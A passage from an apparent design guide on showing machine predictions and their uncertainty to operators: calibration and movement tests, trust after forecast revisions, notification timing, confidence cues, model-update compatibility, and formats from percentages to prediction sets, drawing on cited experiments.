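
This result holds for the average over many episodes, and single episodes can differ widely. Suppose a calibrated score stays at 0.2 until the outcome is known. In 80 percent of episodes it drops to 0, which adds 0.04 to the total, and in 20 percent it jumps to 1, which adds 0.64. The average over all episodes is 0.16. A total of 0.6 for one patient is therefore no evidence of a fault, since up to 27 percent of episodes could reach that total even if the score were perfect. Augenblick and Rabin show how large the total from one episode must be to reject a score at the 5 percent level.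 For a score that starts at 0.2, the threshold is 3.2 by their simplest formula and about 2.2 by a tighter one.

With many episodes, a designer can divide the average movement by the average fall in uncertainty, and the ratio should be close to 1. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the ordinary statistical test for an average only when total movement across the data is at least 3, which takes about 19 episodes if each starts at a probability of 0.2. They found a ratio of 1.20 in predictions of world events by 3,408 forecasters, so the forecasters' probabilities moved 20 percent too much. A baseball website's algorithm for predicting winners had a ratio of 0.93, so its probabilities moved slightly too little.

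#### Finding the cause of excess movement

Without random error, the expected total depends only on the start and end, regardless of how often the designer samples the score. If each reading contains an independent error with variance σ², that error adds an average of 2σ² to the movement at every step. An error with a standard deviation of 0.02, which few operators would notice, adds an average of 0.0008 per step. Over ten minutes, that comes to 0.48 with one reading a second, three times the 0.16 expected from real information, but only 0.008 with one reading a minute. If the total falls sharply when the designer samples less often, noise is the likely cause.

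*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to the changing beliefs of language models, and warns that noise can make a rational agent appear to overreact. This matters less to a display designer, because operators see the noise whatever its source.

Movement can also be excessive because the model doesn't use earlier evidence. For example, the drone application might score each picture separately as 0.8 or 0.2, on a trail where half of all groups are hostile. Hostile groups get 0.8 in 80 percent of pictures, and harmless ones get 0.2 in 80 percent. The scores are calibrated, because 80 percent of the pictures scored 0.8 show hostile groups. But if the errors are independent, consecutive pictures of the same group get different scores 32 percent of the time, and each difference adds 0.36 to the movement. Ten changes of picture add an average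 of 1.15, compared with an expected total of 0.25 for a score that starts at 0.5. The application would therefore pass the calibration check described earlier but fail this one. Combining the evidence from all the pictures would fix this and also make the score more accurate.

The test has two limits. First, the probability must refer to one fixed event. The chance of sepsis "in the next eight hours" covers a different period every time the model runs, so it can rise and fall for good reasons without settling. The designer would have to test a fixed question instead, such as whether the patient develops sepsis before discharge. Second, a useless score can pass. The forecaster who says 30 percent every day has exactly the right amount of movement, so designers still need to check discrimination.

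### Whether revisions cost trust

Some forecasters keep a prediction steady because they fear that changing it will make people trust them less. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters warned that destructive winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of extreme winds was falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the forecast. The storm shrank and moved further offshore, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

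Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, use this case to introduce three experiments on how much revisions and errors each reduce trust. Students were told to advise schools to close on a Wednesday if they expected at least six inches of snow. They saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, made their choice, learned how much snow fell and rated their trust on a six-point scale. In half the main trials the second forecast differed from the first, and in half it turned out to be wrong.

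| Experiment | Participants analysed | Revisions that crossed six inches | Trust lost to a revision | Trust lost to an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | Half | 0.14 points | 0.42 points |
| 2 | 162 | Half | 0.20 points | 0.39 points |
| 3 | 158 | All | 0.35 points | 0.45 points |

Revisions lowered trust in all three experiments, but errors lowered it more. In the first two, participants trusted a revised forecast that proved right more than an unchanged one that proved wrong. In the third, the difference was too small to rule out chance. This comparison is the closest to the choice a forecaster faces when deciding whether to revise.

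The second study, *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), reached the opposite result on revisions. It analysed 398 students who each made 130 decisions using slightly altered forecasts from a real snowstorm in the eastern United States. Successive forecasts differed by as much as eight inches. Each extra inch of revision slightly raised trust, lowering the odds of a worse rating by 7 or 8 percent, while each extra inch of error raised those odds by about 15 percent.

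Burgeno and Joslyn offer several explanations for the conflict. Most of the revisions in the second study were upward, and in 72 percent of those cases even more snow fell than the revised forecast predicted, so the revision was in the right direction. Only 31 percent of revisions crossed the six-inch threshold, compared with at least half in the earlier experiments. Participants may also have taken larger revisions as a sign that the forecast was uncertain, which could have made later errors less surprising. They did expect a wider range of snowfall after a larger revision.

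The earlier experiments give some support to the explanation about the six-inch line, because revisions reduced trust most in the experiment where every revision crossed that line. But the experiments differed in other ways too, and no study has varied only whether revisions cross the line. People plausibly mind a revision more when it reverses what they should do.

Across the studies, errors damaged trust more than revisions did, and people gave the latest forecast at least seven times as much weight as the first. Withholding a better estimate to look consistent is therefore a poor strategy. When a revision changes the recommended action, the display should show the change and the reason for it. In the second study, adding the probability of six or more inches improved both trust and decisions.

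The participants were students who saw one revision per event, so the results don't show how a nurse would react to a score that changed hundreds of times. They are a safer basis for deciding whether to publish an important correction than for justifying the display of every small change.

### Frequent feedback and batched notifications

Evidence suggests that seeing noisy data too often leads to worse decisions. *Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports four experiments in which people managed a shop's stock. In the first, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, 76 students ordered a perishable product over two 30-day games, with demand varying at random within a fixed range. Some ordered and saw results every day, and others once or twice a week. All saw sales for each day, but the daily group made less profit, especially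 when demand varied widely. They seemed to put too much weight on the previous day's sales.

The daily group also made decisions more often, so the first experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more reports from that of having more chances to react. Demand followed the same pattern throughout, so yesterday's sales were almost no help in predicting tomorrow's. The result therefore applies best to outputs that fluctuate around a stable level, such as a daily error rate, and less well to readings from a patient who is getting worse, where the latest one may be the most useful.

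Strategic Finance's *When less (frequent) is more* reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Professionals with a customer satisfaction target received detailed or summary feedback, weekly or monthly. Detailed monthly feedback could lead to better performance than more frequent reports.

Small updates may be a particular problem. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An operator who watches a score rise from 0.40 to 0.60 in twenty steps might overreact to each step, while one who sees the whole change at once might underreact. Neither effect has been tested directly on operators. A sensible precaution is to show the current score along with its change since the operator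 last looked, or over a period that suits the decision.

Designers can also hold messages that don't need an immediate response and deliver them together. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 237 smartphone users in India. After a week of normal use, each participant then spent two weeks receiving notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. Those who got them three times a day reported better attention, better mood and less stress than those who got them as usual. People who got none saw few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing something.

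The trial relied on participants' own reports about everyday phone use, and nearly a third of those who started did not complete enough surveys to be counted. Participants could also open an app at any time to check for urgent messages. The trial supports predictable batches for routine messages, but it did not measure how many urgent events an operator would miss. With batches at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, a message could wait 12 hours overnight, so batching is safe only for messages that can wait until the next delivery.

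### Continuous or occasional confidence cues

An operator may need to know how far to trust the machine even when there is nothing new to report. The system can keep its current confidence score on the screen, or draw attention to the score only when the operator seems to trust the machine too much or too little.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, support the first approach. They gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice on aircraft, a problem Sarter had studied earlier with Schroeder. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw its confidence, continually updated. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. Those who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, judged the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first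 response when that response wasn't working.

Okamura and Yamada (2020) argue in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* for cues that appear only when needed. In their online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint they could rely on the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather but only 50 percent in bad weather, when the researchers expected people to do better by eye. An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the drone was.

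The software inferred over-trust when a participant chose automatic inspection although manual inspection would have been better, and had done the same at one of the previous two checkpoints. It then gave a cue, which was a warning triangle, a falling tone, a short written warning or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, depending on the group. People who received no cue kept relying on the drone in bad weather, although the indicator showed that its reliability had dropped. The cues led people to change their choices and, in at least one group, also improved accuracy. In a later experiment with 70 people, which Okamura and Yamada describe in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, a simple cue also helped with under-trust.

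These results conflict less than they appear to because the studies made different comparisons. McGuirl and Sarter compared continuously updated confidence with a single overall figure, while Okamura and Yamada compared a continuous display of reliability with the same display plus an occasional cue. Neither study tested cues without a continuous display. Together, the studies suggest keeping current confidence visible to operators and adding a cue when their behaviour no longer fits it.

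A permanent display still takes attention. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* cites the workload of continual monitoring as one reason for the recent interest in occasional cues. Some pilots in Taylor's project found an indicator of their position in the dogfight useful but wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive.

Occasional cues are also harder to build, because the system has to estimate whether the person or the machine would do better in each case. In the pothole experiment, the researchers controlled the drone's reliability and designed the pictures so that people would succeed more than 75 percent of the time. A hospital rarely has such figures for each nurse and each kind of patient. If the system's estimates are wrong, the cue could lead a nurse to abandon a correct judgement. Designers without good data on both the person and the machine should start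 with the continuous display.

### When a new version breaks what operators have learned

Operators learn where a system tends to fail, and a model update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that updating to a more accurate model can make the person and the machine perform worse together.

Suppose an image classifier labels 100 pictures, getting all 80 daytime pictures right and all 20 night pictures wrong. Its operator has learned to accept the daytime answers and check the night ones by eye. If she checks perfectly, no errors get through. A new version gets 15 of the night pictures right but makes 10 mistakes on the daytime ones, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent. If the operator keeps her old habit, she will now accept 10 wrong answers, and 15 of her 20 night-time checks will be unnecessary.

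Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent. They found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates for predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital or credit risk. They proposed penalising new errors during retraining, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

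Language models have the same problem. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that updating a base model introduced errors on tasks the previous version had handled correctly, even when developers adapted both versions to the task in the same way. Their training method cut these errors by up to 40 percent in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They did not test whether the reduction improved operators' decisions.

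A new version can also change what a score means. The score threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases varies widely between hospitals that use the same Epic model, so a hospital that switches versions can't assume its old threshold still works. Before release, the designer should run both versions on the same recent cases, repeat the calibration test and list the types of case where the new version makes mistakes the old one didn't. Operators need that list more than the change in overall accuracy.

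Versions should change rarely and on announced dates so that operators can keep up. A team that uses a commercial language model should lock the version where the supplier allows it, so that the model does not change without warning mid-shift. An urgent safety correction may justify an exception, but operators still need to hear about it before they next rely on the system.

### Choosing each rate

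The designer can start with the time between the first sign of an event and the last moment when a response would help, then subtract the time the operator needs. The remainder is the longest delay the machine can add.

Suppose a patient should receive treatment within 60 minutes of the first sign of trouble, and staff need 30 minutes to notice an alert, examine the patient and begin treatment. That leaves 30 minutes for the machine to produce the alert. In the hospital system described earlier, collecting, scoring and displaying the data can take 21 minutes. Requiring three high scores in a row would add another 30, because the model runs every 15 minutes, and the alert would come too late. If the model ran every 5 minutes, the first three steps would take at most 11 minutes and the two extra scores would add 10, so the alert would arrive within 21 minutes.

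Within that limit, each rate has its own rule:

| Rate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Collect data often enough to catch the shortest change that would alter a decision. |
| Recomputing | Run the model when useful new data arrive. If the movement test shows mostly noise, run it less often or improve how it combines evidence. |
| Redrawing | Change a number no more than once a second, and more slowly if the operator can't use each change. Show the age of the data. |
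| Notifying | Interrupt when the action the operator should take changes, with hysteresis to prevent repeats. Batch messages that can wait. |

The system could score the group every second but vibrate the soldier's tablet only when the men first appear or when a new score changes what he should do.

Before launch, the designer should test the chosen settings by replaying past episodes, including quiet periods and the worst emergencies on record. The test should measure how many notifications each operator would have received and how late each true alert would have arrived. If reducing notifications makes true alerts later, the designer can try a wider hysteresis gap before adding any filter that delays the first alert.

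## Choosing how to express uncertainty

A designer with a sound probability still has to choose how to show it. People can make different decisions from the same forecast depending on whether they see a word, a number or a picture. With some formats, many readers don't notice that the forecast is uncertain.

Take a road manager who must decide this evening whether to salt a town's roads. Salting costs $1,000, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night costs $6,000. By the alert formula, he should salt when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17 percent. Tonight's expected low is 34°F, with a 26 percent chance of 32°F or below, so he should salt. The designer could show him this in at least six ways:

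| Format | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Words | "Freezing is possible tonight" |
| Percentage | "26 percent chance of 32°F or below" |
| Frequency | "On 26 of 100 nights like this, the low is 32°F or below" |
| Interval | "80 percent chance that the low will be between 30 and 38°F" |
| Graph | Twenty dots along a temperature scale, five of them at or below 32°F |
| Prediction set | "Road surface at dawn: wet or icy" |

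### Words, percentages and frequencies

The word "possible" conveys that a forecast is uncertain, but not how uncertain. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) reviews studies in which people translated such words into numbers. Their answers for "likely" ranged from 50 to 99 percent. "Possible" had two common meanings, one at about 5 percent and the other at about 55, so whether a manager salts the roads depends on which meaning they assume.

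Words for probability cause more confusion when one person writes a forecast and another reads it. A forecaster may write "likely" to mean 60 percent, and the night manager may take it to mean 90 percent. LeClerc cites research in which people understood climate risks better when each word was paired with a numerical range. A designer who has to use words can add ranges too. Words alone are best when nobody has tested the figure.

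A percentage suits a decision with a known threshold, since the manager only has to compare 26 with 17. But it doesn't show what it is a percentage of, a problem Gigerenzer and colleagues found with rain forecasts. Giving the chances of both outcomes can help. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment in which fewer people misread the chance of rain as a share of the area or the day if the forecast also gave the chance of no rain.

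A frequency includes the reference class, such as "nights like this", but people also react to the size of the counts. In one experiment that LeClerc reviews, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. Designers should therefore use the same denominator throughout, such as "26 in 100" and "4 in 100" rather than "26 in 100" and "1 in 25".

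Relative risks such as "twice the usual risk" are more misleading than absolute probabilities. The phrase describes a rise from 1 to 2 percent as well as one from 30 to 60 percent, but a road manager should salt the roads only in the second case. In a study that LeClerc cites, more patients chose a medicine when its benefit was described in relative terms. A designer who shows a relative risk should put the absolute probability next to it.

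### What numbers add to a forecast

In a study summarised by Joslyn and Savelli, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that people given numerical uncertainty estimates made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people given a single value. The estimates also seemed to offset some of the harm from forecast errors. These findings contradict the view of some forecasters, who leave out probabilities because they expect the public to misunderstand them.

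LeClerc describes a road-salting experiment of this sort in detail. It used the costs in the example above, and 304 students each made 120 decisions. Some saw only the expected low, while others also saw a probability of freezing, as a percentage or a frequency, or advice on whether to salt. In half the trials the forecast missed the observed temperature by an average of 3.3°F, and in the other half by 6.5°F. The table covers the 150 students in the analysis who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The losses are averages per night compared with the best possible decisions, calculated from the probabilities to remove luck:

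| Forecast | Loss with smaller errors | Loss with larger errors | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Students given numerical probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than students without them. Whether the probability was expressed as a percentage or a frequency made little difference. Larger forecast errors worsened all students' decisions, but less so for those who had a probability. Trust also fell as errors grew, with no clear sign that probabilities reduced this decline.

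Among the 134 students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, those given probabilities did no better overall than those without them. They also trusted the accurate forecasts less when those came second. A system that performs badly in its first weeks may therefore lose the benefit of showing its uncertainty, which is a reason to test it before launch without showing operators its outputs.

The students given only a temperature evidently allowed for error, since their most common cut-off for salting was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. If a system hides uncertainty from operators, they have to guess how large it is.

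Students who were given probabilities still had trouble finding the right threshold. Only two of 155 reported comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. The few who named a cut-off gave an average of 31 percent if they saw percentages and 27 percent if they saw frequencies, far above the correct 17 percent. With either cut-off, the manager who sees only "26 percent" would leave the roads unsalted. As with sepsis alerts, the screen should show the threshold next to the probability.

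Probabilities shown to operators also need to be well calibrated. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles with AI advice, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20 percent. This is stronger evidence for calibration than the rain and loan experiments described earlier, although logic puzzles have definite answers and solving them involves none of the distractions of a control room.

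### Intervals

An interval shows how much a quantity might vary, which suits decisions about amounts. If heavier frost needs more salt, the manager needs to know that the low could plausibly be 30°F. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports experiments in which people given intervals were more decisive than people given a single temperature, and better at spotting unreliable forecasts. They also expected a narrower range of outcomes, because people without an interval overestimated the uncertainty.

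The interval is less useful for deciding whether to salt. If the errors are symmetric, there is a 10 percent chance of a low below 30°F and a 50 percent chance of one below 34°F. The manager can work out only that the chance of 32°F or below is between 10 and 50 percent, so he can't tell whether it is above 17 percent. If he assumes that every temperature inside the interval is equally likely, as people often do, he will estimate 30 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correct figure is 26 percent.

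An interval's width also depends on the percentage the designer chose. The same forecast gives an interval of 30 to 38°F at 80 percent and about 28 to 40°F at 95 percent. An interval is therefore almost useless without its percentage. Designers should use the same percentage on every screen.

### The deterministic construal error

Savelli and Joslyn also showed participants a forecast with the interval drawn as a bracket. The middle of the bracket marked the most likely temperature, and the ends marked the limits of the 80 percent interval. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36 percent of participants thought the bracket showed how the temperature would change over the day, with the daytime high at the top and the night-time low at the bottom.

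The deterministic construal error is reading a display of uncertainty as if it showed a definite quantity. It can change a decision. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to spend $1,000 on salting, and the expected low is 36°F, with an interval from 31°F to 41°F. The chance of freezing is about 15 percent, so he should not salt. If he reads 31°F as the forecast low, he will think a freeze is certain and spend the money needlessly.

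Joslyn and Savelli tried to remove the error by redesigning the picture. They used broken lines and blurred ends, which visualisation experts recommend for showing uncertainty. They also turned the bracket around so that readers would see the main forecast first, moved the key inside the bracket, and drew a line between the actual high and low. People made the error at about the same rate in every version. Some even made it when the forecast was a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, although they had to add and subtract to get the wrong answer.

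The error nearly disappeared when participants read the same interval in plain text, and 94 percent correctly identified the high and the low. The text was also as good as the bracket for decisions and trust, so in this task the graphic added a risk of misunderstanding and no measurable benefit.

The "cone of uncertainty" on hurricane forecast maps causes a similar error. The cone surrounds the possible paths of the storm's centre, and it widens because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be on later days. Many readers think it shows the size of the storm. Ruginski and colleagues (2016) compared the cone with other displays, including a single path and a set of possible paths. People who saw displays of uncertainty tended to infer that damage would grow over time, but people who saw a single path did not. The set of paths reduced this error compared with the cone. Joslyn and Savelli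 don't report what percentage of readers misread the cone, so its error rate can't be compared with the bracket's 36 percent.

When a forecast map draws separate possible paths for a storm, people expect more damage if one of the lines crosses their location, even though the lines are only a sample of where the storm could go. A town between two lines may be just as much at risk.

Joslyn and Savelli think people make the error because a single outcome is easier to consider than many, and because they have seen similar displays of definite quantities. Weather sites often show daily highs and lows, so participants expected them. Once readers think they know what a picture means, they may ignore the key. Having an experimenter read the key aloud did not help, although people made fewer errors after they had used the forecast once. A direct statement that the cone's width does not show the storm's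 size did reduce misreading of the cone.

Most studies of uncertainty graphics can't detect this error because their questions, such as "How likely is a low of 30°F?", reveal to participants that the graphic shows likelihoods. Savelli and Joslyn found the error by chance when they asked for the most likely temperature. A favourable result is therefore weaker evidence for a graphic if participants already knew that the graphic showed uncertainty.

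### When a graph helps

Graphs are most useful when operators have different thresholds or can act at several different times. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested this with bus arrivals. A bus due in nine minutes might come early, so someone who reaches the stop in eight could still miss it. How early to arrive depends on how bad it would be to miss the bus, so no single recommendation suits everyone.

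Participants saw one of five kinds of graph showing the chance of a bus arriving over time, a graph with only one arrival time, or a text message giving an 85 percent chance that the bus would arrive in at least seven minutes. Participants who saw information about uncertainty chose better times than those who saw a single arrival time. Dot plots and cumulative curves produced the best results, although the text did about as well at some probability levels while giving less information.

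A dot plot shows a probability as dots that people can count. If each of 20 dots represents a 5 percent chance, three dots before the seven-minute mark mean a 15 percent chance that the bus comes before then. A cumulative curve shows the chance that the bus will have come by any given time. The road manager could use either display to see how the chance of freezing changes if the critical temperature is 31°F on a bridge instead of 32°F on a road.

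Maps suit decisions about places, since a list of probabilities for every street would take too long to read. Cheong and colleagues (2016) compared text descriptions of wildfire risk with maps on which warmer colours meant a higher chance of burning. People made much the same decisions about evacuating with either format when they had time to consider, but made better decisions with the coloured maps when under time pressure.

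Joslyn and Savelli also review tornado maps that coloured areas by probability. These maps led to more protective action than an ordinary warning outline when the chance of a tornado was above 50 or 60 percent, but made little difference below about 40 percent. Many alerts worth acting on are in that lower range, so graphs for those alerts also need to show the threshold for acting.

Researchers disagree about plots that show many forecasts as separate lines. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* found that people estimated probabilities with the least bias from such plots, while plots that summarised the forecasts led them to overestimate. In a study of ice thickness that Joslyn and Savelli describe, the separate lines made the forecast seem more uncertain than the other formats did, although decisions were no worse. The two studies tested different judgements,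 which may explain the conflict. A designer who uses these lines should add the relevant number, such as "5 of 20 forecasts reach freezing".

### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, called its coverage. It suits questions with several distinct answers, such as which disease a patient has or which type of vehicle is in a picture. Conformal prediction is a common way to build one, and it works with any model that scores the possible answers.

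Suppose the road manager's software estimates whether the surface at dawn will be dry, wet, icy or snowy, and the designer wants 90 percent coverage. The designer takes 99 past nights that the developers did not use for training. Each night's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the surface that occurred, so a larger score means a worse prediction. The designer then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 is 90.

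Suppose this cut-off is 0.85. From then on, the software lists every surface with a probability of at least 15 percent. Tonight the model gives 62 percent to wet, 20 to icy, 12 to dry and 6 to snowy, so the list is "wet or icy". If the probability of wet had been higher, the list might have had only one item, so a longer list indicates more uncertainty.

The list doesn't show how likely each item is. The manager can't see that a wet road is three times as likely as an icy one, or compare the chance of ice or snow with his threshold. The list also leaves out snow, which may be the outcome he most needs to prepare for. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the designer can put them beside the items.

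The 90 percent is also an average over all nights. Software could reach it with sets that include the true surface 95 percent of the time on eight nights out of nine, but only half the time on the ninth, perhaps when storms arrive. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the value of these sets remains elusive because it is unclear how coverage relates to what decision makers want. A manager may want to avoid missing ice, but the guarantee counts a missed dry road as equally bad.

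The guarantee can also encourage designers to use too little data, because it holds for any number of past cases. But it holds only on average over all the samples the designer might have drawn. With 19 past nights instead of 99, there is about an 8 percent chance that the software's actual coverage is below 80 percent. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may therefore rely on samples that are too small, with serious consequences.

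#### How people use the sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists with the same coverage. This supports letting the length of a list vary with the model's uncertainty.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found a narrower benefit. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 photographs with no help, the model's best guess, its ten best guesses or a prediction set. Only the guesses came with probabilities. On ordinary photographs, people with sets were no more accurate than people with guesses, and sometimes less accurate. The sets helped with photographs the researchers had degraded with blur, frost or snow, where the model's probabilities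 were less reliable.

The length of some sets may explain the weaker results. With 1,000 possible labels, more than half of the model's sets for ordinary photographs had at most one label, but about 5 percent had over 100, too many for an operator to check during a shift. For cervical cell images, *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets reliably included the true class but often added classes that experts thought unlikely.

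Prediction sets can also improve people's accuracy more on some groups of cases than on others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found this in trials on three tasks. Giving every group the same coverage widened the gap, because it required longer sets for the groups that were hardest to predict, and longer sets help people less. Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving the groups sets of similar length instead.

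A related system offers the operator a short list of actions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested one with 1,600 people playing a game about containing a wildfire. At each step an AI agent scored the burning squares, and the player had to choose among those whose scores were close to the best. They adjusted how close a score had to be based on how well people played. Players with the best setting scored about 30 percent higher than players without help, and over 2 percent higher than the agent alone.

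Most of that 30 percent probably came from the agent, which was much better at the game than unaided players, so the 2 percent is the better measure of what people added. The lists are not guaranteed to contain the best action, and players could not choose anything else. That restriction may suit a game, but an operator who can see that every listed action is wrong should be able to choose another.

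A designer can make prediction sets more useful by deciding in advance what operators should do with a set of each size. For a tuberculosis test based on cough recordings, *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* proposes using a set with one label to support a decision about the patient, and retesting when the set contains both labels. It also recommends calibrating by patient, because several coughs from one person are not independent. If a retest would take too long, or most sets contain both labels, a calibrated percentage will probably be more useful.

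### Colour

Colour attracts attention quickly but can show either how likely an event is or how bad it would be. Weather maps often use deeper colours for heavier rain, and many risk scales combine likelihood and severity. An operator who sees a dark red area may not know whether it means a likely event, a severe one or both.

People agree that red means the greatest danger, but they disagree about the order of the other colours. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which 58 percent of participants put the colours of the scale that the United States once used for terrorist threats in the wrong order. In another study, people ranked the chance of a thunderstorm much as the researchers intended when maps showed it through brightness, saturation or transparency, but not when they showed it through hue.

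A designer can show probability with one hue, from pale to strong, and severity with a different feature, such as an icon. Red is best kept for outputs that need immediate action. The legend should name the event, as in "chance of ice", and the numerical probability should remain available for anyone who can't distinguish the shades.

This advice needs qualifying because maps with several hues helped people under time pressure in the wildfire study. Warm colours on those maps meant a greater chance of fire, and the right response was to get away. Familiar warning colours may be worth the loss of precision when operators have only seconds and face one obvious danger. These colours are more likely to cause a deterministic construal error when the same screen also shows rainfall or temperature.

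### Precision and detail on demand

The decimals in a score of 26.37 percent imply a precision that the evidence rarely supports. If it froze on 26 of 100 past nights with this score, the standard error of that rate is about 4.4 percentage points. The designer would need about 7,700 such nights to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. "About 25 percent" is therefore a fairer description of the record.

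Rounding can also remove information that matters. If risks are rounded to the nearest 5 percent, a risk of 2 percent becomes zero, and an operator may ignore it even if the threshold is 1 percent. Scores of 16 and 18 percent become 15 and 20, so a two-point difference looks like five points. The software should compare the unrounded score with the threshold, and the screen should use finer steps at low probabilities. Those steps should be no smaller than the test data can support, and no smaller than the differences that could change a decision.

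Operators sometimes need more detail than fits in one line. The designer can show the probability and the threshold first, and let operators open the interval, the reference class and the system's past record when they need them. In a written answer, highlighting uncertain words, covered in the next section, can serve as a similar first layer.

In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues tested how much extra detail people ask for. In the study, 192 online workers played electricity grid operators who had to cut the power if the wind was likely to exceed 50 miles per hour, because fallen lines could start a fire. Each trial began with one forecast line on a graph, and participants could add up to 19 more by clicking a button.

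When extra forecast lines were free, people looked at five or six lines in total, and at more when the outcome was unclear. The order of the lines made little difference in this case. When each extra line cost one cent, many people decided from the first line alone, and their decisions were worse if that line was the highest or lowest forecast.

The workers earned only a few dollars, so a cent may have mattered more to them than a click would to a real grid operator. But reading detail takes time, and during an emergency operators may never open the second layer. The first layer therefore has to be enough for a reasonable decision. It should never be the most extreme of several forecasts, and it should include any warning that current conditions are unlike the data the model was built on.

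### How far the findings apply to trained operators

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who had little at stake and were often seeing the display for the first time. Trained operators see the same display hundreds of times and learn what outcomes follow, so they may stop making some of these errors. Misreadings fell after a single use of the temperature bracket, which supports this.

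Training does not reliably prevent the errors, however. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study in which professional weather forecasters interpreted a map coloured by the probability of measurable rain, and a third of them thought that deeper red meant more rain. In another study, almost half of the specialists in emergency management, farming, water and energy read a grey area, which marked the probability of near-normal temperatures, as a forecast of normal temperatures. Experience may even have made these mistakes more likely, because professionals see many maps on which colour does show an amount.

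Operators' opinions of a display are also weak evidence that it works. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) surveyed 42 nurses, who rated graphs with calibrated intervals as clear, trustworthy and useful. The survey did not test whether they read the graphs correctly or made better decisions. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study of climate graphics in which people's perceived understanding of a graph was largely unrelated to their actual understanding. Still, one nurse asked for evidence that the probabilities had been successful, which is a good reason to make the track record easy to check.

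The advantage of showing numeric uncertainty instead of a single value probably carries over to operators' work better than the ranking of particular graphs does. It holds for people with and without a college education, and the instructor pilots described earlier also did better when they saw updated confidence. None of these studies tested operators who had to read a percentage while answering a radio and watching other screens. Designers should trust the laboratory results least where the operator will be busiest, and allow for the most common misreadings even among experts.

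### Matching the format to the task

The time limits below are judgements based on these studies, because no experiment has compared all the formats at several speeds. When the operator has only seconds, the designer has to do more of the interpretation in advance.

| Task | Time available | Show first | Keep one step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act or wait at a known threshold | Seconds | The condition, with a fixed colour or sound once the threshold is passed | Percentage |
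| Act or wait at a known threshold | Minutes | Percentage and threshold in text | Frequency with its reference class, and past record |
| Decide how much to prepare | Minutes | Interval in text, with its percentage | Dot plot |
| Choose when to act, or weigh several thresholds | Minutes | Dot plot or cumulative curve, with the key number in text | Separate forecast lines |
| Choose where to act | Seconds | Map in familiar warning colours, with the event named | Percentage for each place |
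| Choose where to act | Minutes | Map in shades of one hue, with percentages | Separate forecasts |
| Identify one of several possibilities | Minutes | Short prediction set with calibrated probabilities | Unlisted answers that would be dangerous to miss |
| Use an output whose confidence nobody has tested | Any | The output, with "reliability unknown" | The evidence behind it |

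## Presenting written answers and the work of AI agents

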